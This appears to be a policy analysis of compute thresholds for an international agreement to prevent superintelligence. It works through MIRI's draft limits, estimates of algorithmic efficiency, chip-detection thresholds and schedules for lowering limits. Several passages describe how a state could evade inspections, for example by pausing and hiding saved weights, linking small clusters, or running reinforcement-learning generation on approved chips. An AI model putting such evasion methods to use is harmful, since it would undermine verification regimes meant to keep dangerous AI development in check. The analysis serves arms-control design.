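The time in the formula should be the longest period for which a state could keep a secret training run going, with or without interruptions, before anyone noticed. The interval between inspections works only if an inspection would end the run. Developers regularly save a model's weights during training, so a state could stop the run before a visit, hide the saved file and continue after the inspectors left. If inspectors came every three months and only counted chips, they would find the same 80 chips each time, and after a year the state would have completed a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The period might be a few months if inspectors can check what the chips have been doing,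 but it could be years if they can only count them.

Improvements in algorithms put a practical limit on how long a training run should last. Suppose that each year the same model takes a third of the compute it took the year before, and that a state has enough chips to train it in two years. If the state waits a year before starting, the run takes only eight months, so it finishes after 20 months instead of 24. In general, a state can finish sooner by waiting if a run started now would take longer than 1 ÷ ln *g* years, where *g* is the yearly improvement. That is about 11 months for a threefold improvement and under seven months for a sixfold one.

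A period of one year would therefore cover most sensible training runs while algorithms improve this quickly and the state can get the improvements. If an agreement also slowed research, longer runs would become worthwhile again, and inspectors would have to worry about smaller numbers of chips.

### The limits in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

MIRI has proposed numbers in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper sets out a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft has four main limits.

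| What the limit applies to | Limit | Consequence of exceeding it | H100s to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited | 320 |
| Post-training | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Prohibited | 32 |
| A training run | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Inspectors must approve and may monitor it | 3 |
| A cluster of chips | 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must be in a declared, monitored facility | |

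Post-training is any training that follows pre-training. In the draft, it also includes all further training of models that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had already been trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released the weights for many of them, so governments can't stop people from using those models, but they could still prevent large modifications.

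The authors chose a low main limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think a limit that is too high could be disastrous. They set it slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model they considered close to the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. By Epoch's estimate, Grok 4 took more than 160 times as much. If two models from about the same period can both be near the state of the art with such different amounts of training compute, compute is a loose measure of what a model can do. This supports a low limit, but it also makes any particular limit hard to defend.

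The 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP limit is meant to be too high for hobbyists to cross by accident, and models trained with that much compute have so far appeared harmless. The 16-chip limit is a compromise between danger and practicality. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, and smaller clusters would be even harder to find. At that price, the 320 chips needed for a prohibited 90-day run would cost about $10 million, which many companies could afford. Scher and colleagues describe the numbers as their best guesses and expect governments to revise them.

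We can use the formula to check whether the limits on cluster size and training compute are consistent. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s each, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in a year and would take five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Scher and colleagues assumed 8-bit arithmetic and 50% use, and calculated that the cluster would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 7.3 days and 10<sup>24</sup> in two years. Under either set of assumptions, the largest unmonitored cluster could not complete a prohibited training run within a year.

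The post-training limit fits less well. The same 16 chips would reach 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in about six months, or in 73 days on the paper's assumptions. Someone could therefore download a powerful model and break the post-training limit on a cluster that nobody has to monitor. The paper says the cluster limit might have to come down to eight chips, but that would only double the time. At the paper's assumed speed, the limit would have to be three chips for the prohibited post-training to take at least a year.

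Someone could also link several small clusters. Twenty clusters of 16 chips make 320, enough for a prohibited run in 90 days if they can work together efficiently. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them or work together over a network. It also limits the total memory of a cluster, to make secret distributed training harder. Linked clusters would therefore legally count as one, but inspectors would still have to find the connection between them.

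Other proposals have much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit training above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, while *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) both set the limit at 10<sup>27</sup>. For a 90-day run, the limits in the four proposals correspond to between 320 and 320,000 chips. That is a factor of 1,000, compared with a factor of eight between the IAEA and its best-known critics in the dispute over plutonium.

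Miotti also proposes limiting the processing rate to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, and Aguirre to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. These are the full rates of about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Running at 40% of its full rate, a system at Miotti's limit would need about eight years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, while one at Aguirre's would need nine and a half months. Two proposals with the same limit on total compute can therefore leave inspectors very different amounts of time.

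### How quickly the number goes out of date

Algorithmic efficiency is the level of capability that a given amount of training compute produces. When it rises threefold, a state can train an equally capable model with a third of the chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and would take about 1,000 in 2024.

Published estimates of the rate vary widely and lead to very different numbers of chips. The table starts from the 160,000 chips for a model like Grok 4 and shows how many would be enough for an equally capable model two years later under each estimate.

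| Basis of the estimate | Yearly improvement (range) | Chips needed after two years (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, four estimates combined | 2.5x (1.5–7.5x) | 25,000 (69,000–2,800) |
| Research from 2024 | 3x (2–6x) | 17,800 (40,000–4,400) |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6x (1–50x) | 4,400 (160,000–64) |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the best algorithms | 9x (3–40x) | 2,000 (17,800–100) |
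| Stress test | 60x | 44 |

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper on language models by Anson Ho and others. Scher and Thiergart use it, and so does MIRI's draft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold, also based on research from 2024. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses threefold as a deliberately conservative figure and mentions a newer estimate of sixfold.

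The 6x figure is based on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. To find out how much of a model's score came from compute, the paper looks at families of models that a developer had trained with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute. It attributes any further improvement in newer models to better algorithms.

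Only three model families had enough data, all from Meta's LLaMA series and with four models each. Results for two of them implied that compute needs fell four- or fivefold a year, while the third implied twentyfold. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the third result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their central estimate of sixfold a year averages these differing results, so the true figure could be well above or below it.

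The higher estimate of 9x may be more relevant to inspectors. It is based on the models with the best algorithms at each point in time, whether or not they were the most capable. A state trying to stay below a chip limit would use those algorithms, but it would have to know them first, and companies keep some of their best ones secret.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates into a rate of about 2.5x a year. The main estimate measures how fast the cost of running models that reach a given score on graduate-level science questions is falling, excluding hardware improvements. Training costs may not fall at the same rate, so the figure is less suitable for setting a limit on training. The paper notes that existing estimates differ by a factor of ten.

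The 60x rate in the table is slightly above the top of Ho and colleagues' range and is more useful as a stress test than as a forecast. At that rate, a limit designed to stop the equivalent of 160,000 chips would have to stop 44 chips two years later. An inspectorate that relied on finding large data centres could not do that.

Any constant rate is also a simplification, because much of the progress has come from a few large advances. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains at 2023 compute levels, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would cut the number of chips required from 160,000 to 22,000 with very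 little warning.

The gain also seems to depend on the size of the run. The 2024 research implied a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7x a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that for runs of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP the gain may have been only twentyfold, or 1.35x a year. An H100 finishes a run that small in 25 seconds, so this is weak evidence about runs of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Still, if the pattern continues at larger scales, a low limit should go out of date more slowly than a high one.

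AI itself could speed up the decline by taking over AI research. In Tadepalli's simulations, software progress kept accelerating with no additional chips or researchers in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of such an acceleration, because the data are too poor to estimate one. It is still a serious possibility for a chip limit, because governments might choose a schedule based on past progress just as progress was becoming much faster.

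### When the chips become hard to find

A fall in the number of chips matters most when it takes the number below what inspectors can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which use 10 megawatts of power and need conspicuous cooling equipment. At 1,000, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit into a 12-metre shipping container. This detection estimate comes from a single analysis and applies to operators who aren't hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if operators deliberately concealed them.

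The number of chips needed for a Grok 4-class model would fall from 160,000 to 10,000 in about two and a half years if efficiency grew 3x a year, and in 19 months if it grew 6x. Scher and Thiergart also cite an improvement of about 1.6x a year in chips' performance per watt. If satellites can only find facilities above 10 megawatts, a facility with enough chips for the model would drop below that threshold after about 21 months at the 3x rate and 15 months at the 6x rate. Counting in H100-equivalents adjusts for faster chips but not for the smaller buildings that house them.

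Chip tracking is less sensitive to the size of the run, but it misses any chips that nobody registered at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch data linking 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million untraced. If these were as fast as H100s, they would be enough for about six 90-day runs of Grok 4's size today. If training became three times as efficient each year, they would be enough two years later for 56 runs producing equally capable models.

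This decline matters for a ban on a fixed capability, such as the ability to help design a biological weapon. A ban would usually need a fixed standard, because a prohibited system is still dangerous after someone else builds a better one. Scher and Thiergart point out that if governments care only about who has the most capable model, they may be able to concentrate on the actors with the most compute. Better algorithms help those actors too, so a state with a few thousand chips would probably remain behind.

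### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers the compute in a training run, but a model's abilities also depend on work done before and after it.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and its developer uses the scores to adjust its weights. Scher and colleagues count this as training, so its FLOP belong in the total. It is hard to recognise because much of the work is generating answers, which the model also does for ordinary users. A state might generate the answers on chips that inspectors had approved only for running models, then adjust the weights on a smaller, hidden cluster. Inspectors who checked only the hidden cluster's capacity would underestimate the total.

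The formula also leaves out the computation a finished model does before it answers. Ho and colleagues found that every model that had advanced the frontier since October 2024 was a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length. Two states with identical models could therefore have different capabilities if one used more chips to run its model.

An agreement could include a separate quantity for chips used to run models. This would be useful if governments feared large numbers of AI systems doing research or hacking, because the number of chips limits how many copies of a model can work at once. It would be much less useful if a single answer from a model could do the damage, for example by explaining how to make a weapon.

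Distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, makes it unclear which compute to count. The second model can benefit from the first model's large training run without repeating it. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimates because the compute of the final run may be a poor guide to how such a model got its abilities. If a smaller model were trained on the output of GPT-4's successor, counting only the smaller model's FLOP could miss most of the compute that contributed to it.

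MIRI's draft would control some of this. In runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, developers could use only approved methods, and inspectors would check methods of generating training data, among others. Smaller runs would not be covered, and developers could still use existing models as teachers.

The IAEA's 8 kg allows for plutonium lost in manufacture, but the chip formula does not allow for failed runs or preliminary experiments. A state training its first large model would probably have both, and so need more chips than the formula gives. Leaving them out is the cautious choice, because another state may already have done the experiments and published or leaked the results.

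### Keeping an AI limit up to date

Governments could start with a limit far below the compute they consider dangerous. The margin lasts for

years = ln(margin) ÷ ln(yearly improvement)

Suppose a prohibited system takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today and the limit is 10<sup>24</sup>, a margin of 100. The limit would stay below what the system needs for 4.2 years if efficiency grew 3x a year, 2.6 years at 6x and just over one year at 60x. A tenfold margin would last half as long.

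A wide margin makes the inspectors' job much harder from the first day. For a 90-day run, a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP means looking for 320 chips instead of 32,000. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A wide margin therefore makes sense only if governments have already registered nearly all chips. The lower limit would also cover many more harmless projects. The draft allows exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but someone has to examine each request.

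Lowering the limit on a schedule would spread this burden over time. The agreement could divide the limit by three every year unless its members decided otherwise. If the limit started at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the number of chips needed to reach it in a 90-day run would fall from 32,000 to 10,700 after one year and about 1,200 after three. Companies would know in advance what they could train, and inspectors would have time to prepare to inspect smaller facilities.

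The main advantage of a schedule is political. The cost of inspections helped keep the IAEA's values unchanged for decades, and the companies and governments affected by an AI limit would have similar reasons to resist lowering it. If the limit fell automatically, they would need an agreement to stop the reductions.

Limits would not fall automatically under MIRI's draft. The head of its technical body could change a limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto on the Council, so either could block a lasting reduction. In *Keep the Future Human*, the international agency could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that seemed safe, after discussion with the member states. Those discussions could also delay a reduction.

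A schedule can still be wrong. If governments assumed a rate of 3x a year and the true rate was 6x, the limit would be four times too high after two years and eight times too high after three. The limit would also soon become too small to use. Sixteen chips, divided by three each year, leave fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and they consider it wrong to monitor those computers.

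This is why they also want to restrict research on better algorithms. If the restrictions worked, the limit would last longer, and inspectors would not need to check home computers. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. A ban would also be hard to verify, although they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Koopmanschap and Barten list the effect of such bans as a question for future work, so nobody yet knows how many years the bans would add to the limit.

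Besides limiting training compute, an agreement might prohibit any model that performed too well on tests of dangerous abilities. Scher and colleagues would prefer to base the limit on capabilities, but these are hard to predict, so they use compute to decide which training runs may start. During an approved run, inspectors could test saved versions of the model and order a pause if they found worrying abilities.

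Tests can catch a model that has become dangerous through distillation, reinforcement learning or a better algorithm, even if its FLOP count is low. But they work only on models that inspectors know about. A test after training may also come too late, because someone could already have copied the weights. Inspectors have to make sure the developer has given them the right model. They also have to decide how much computation it may use for each answer, because a model that passes with one minute of computation might fail with an hour.

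Test results would be most useful for adjusting the schedule. MIRI's draft requires monitoring of runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, partly so that inspectors can see how capable models trained with a given amount of compute are becoming. If this year's models at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP performed as well as last year's at 6 × 10<sup>23</sup>, inspectors would have direct evidence that a threefold reduction was too small. They would still miss secret advances, but they would no longer have to rely on a rate estimated years earlier.

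Governments would need to allow for false alarms. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their capability scale could detect a sudden doubling in the speed of progress. With moderate noise in the data, it detected the doubling within two to three months. When there was no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average. For nuclear accounts, SAGSI recommended a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Governments could accept a 38% rate for a signal that starts a review, but could hardly accept it for one that automatically shuts down a country's data centres.
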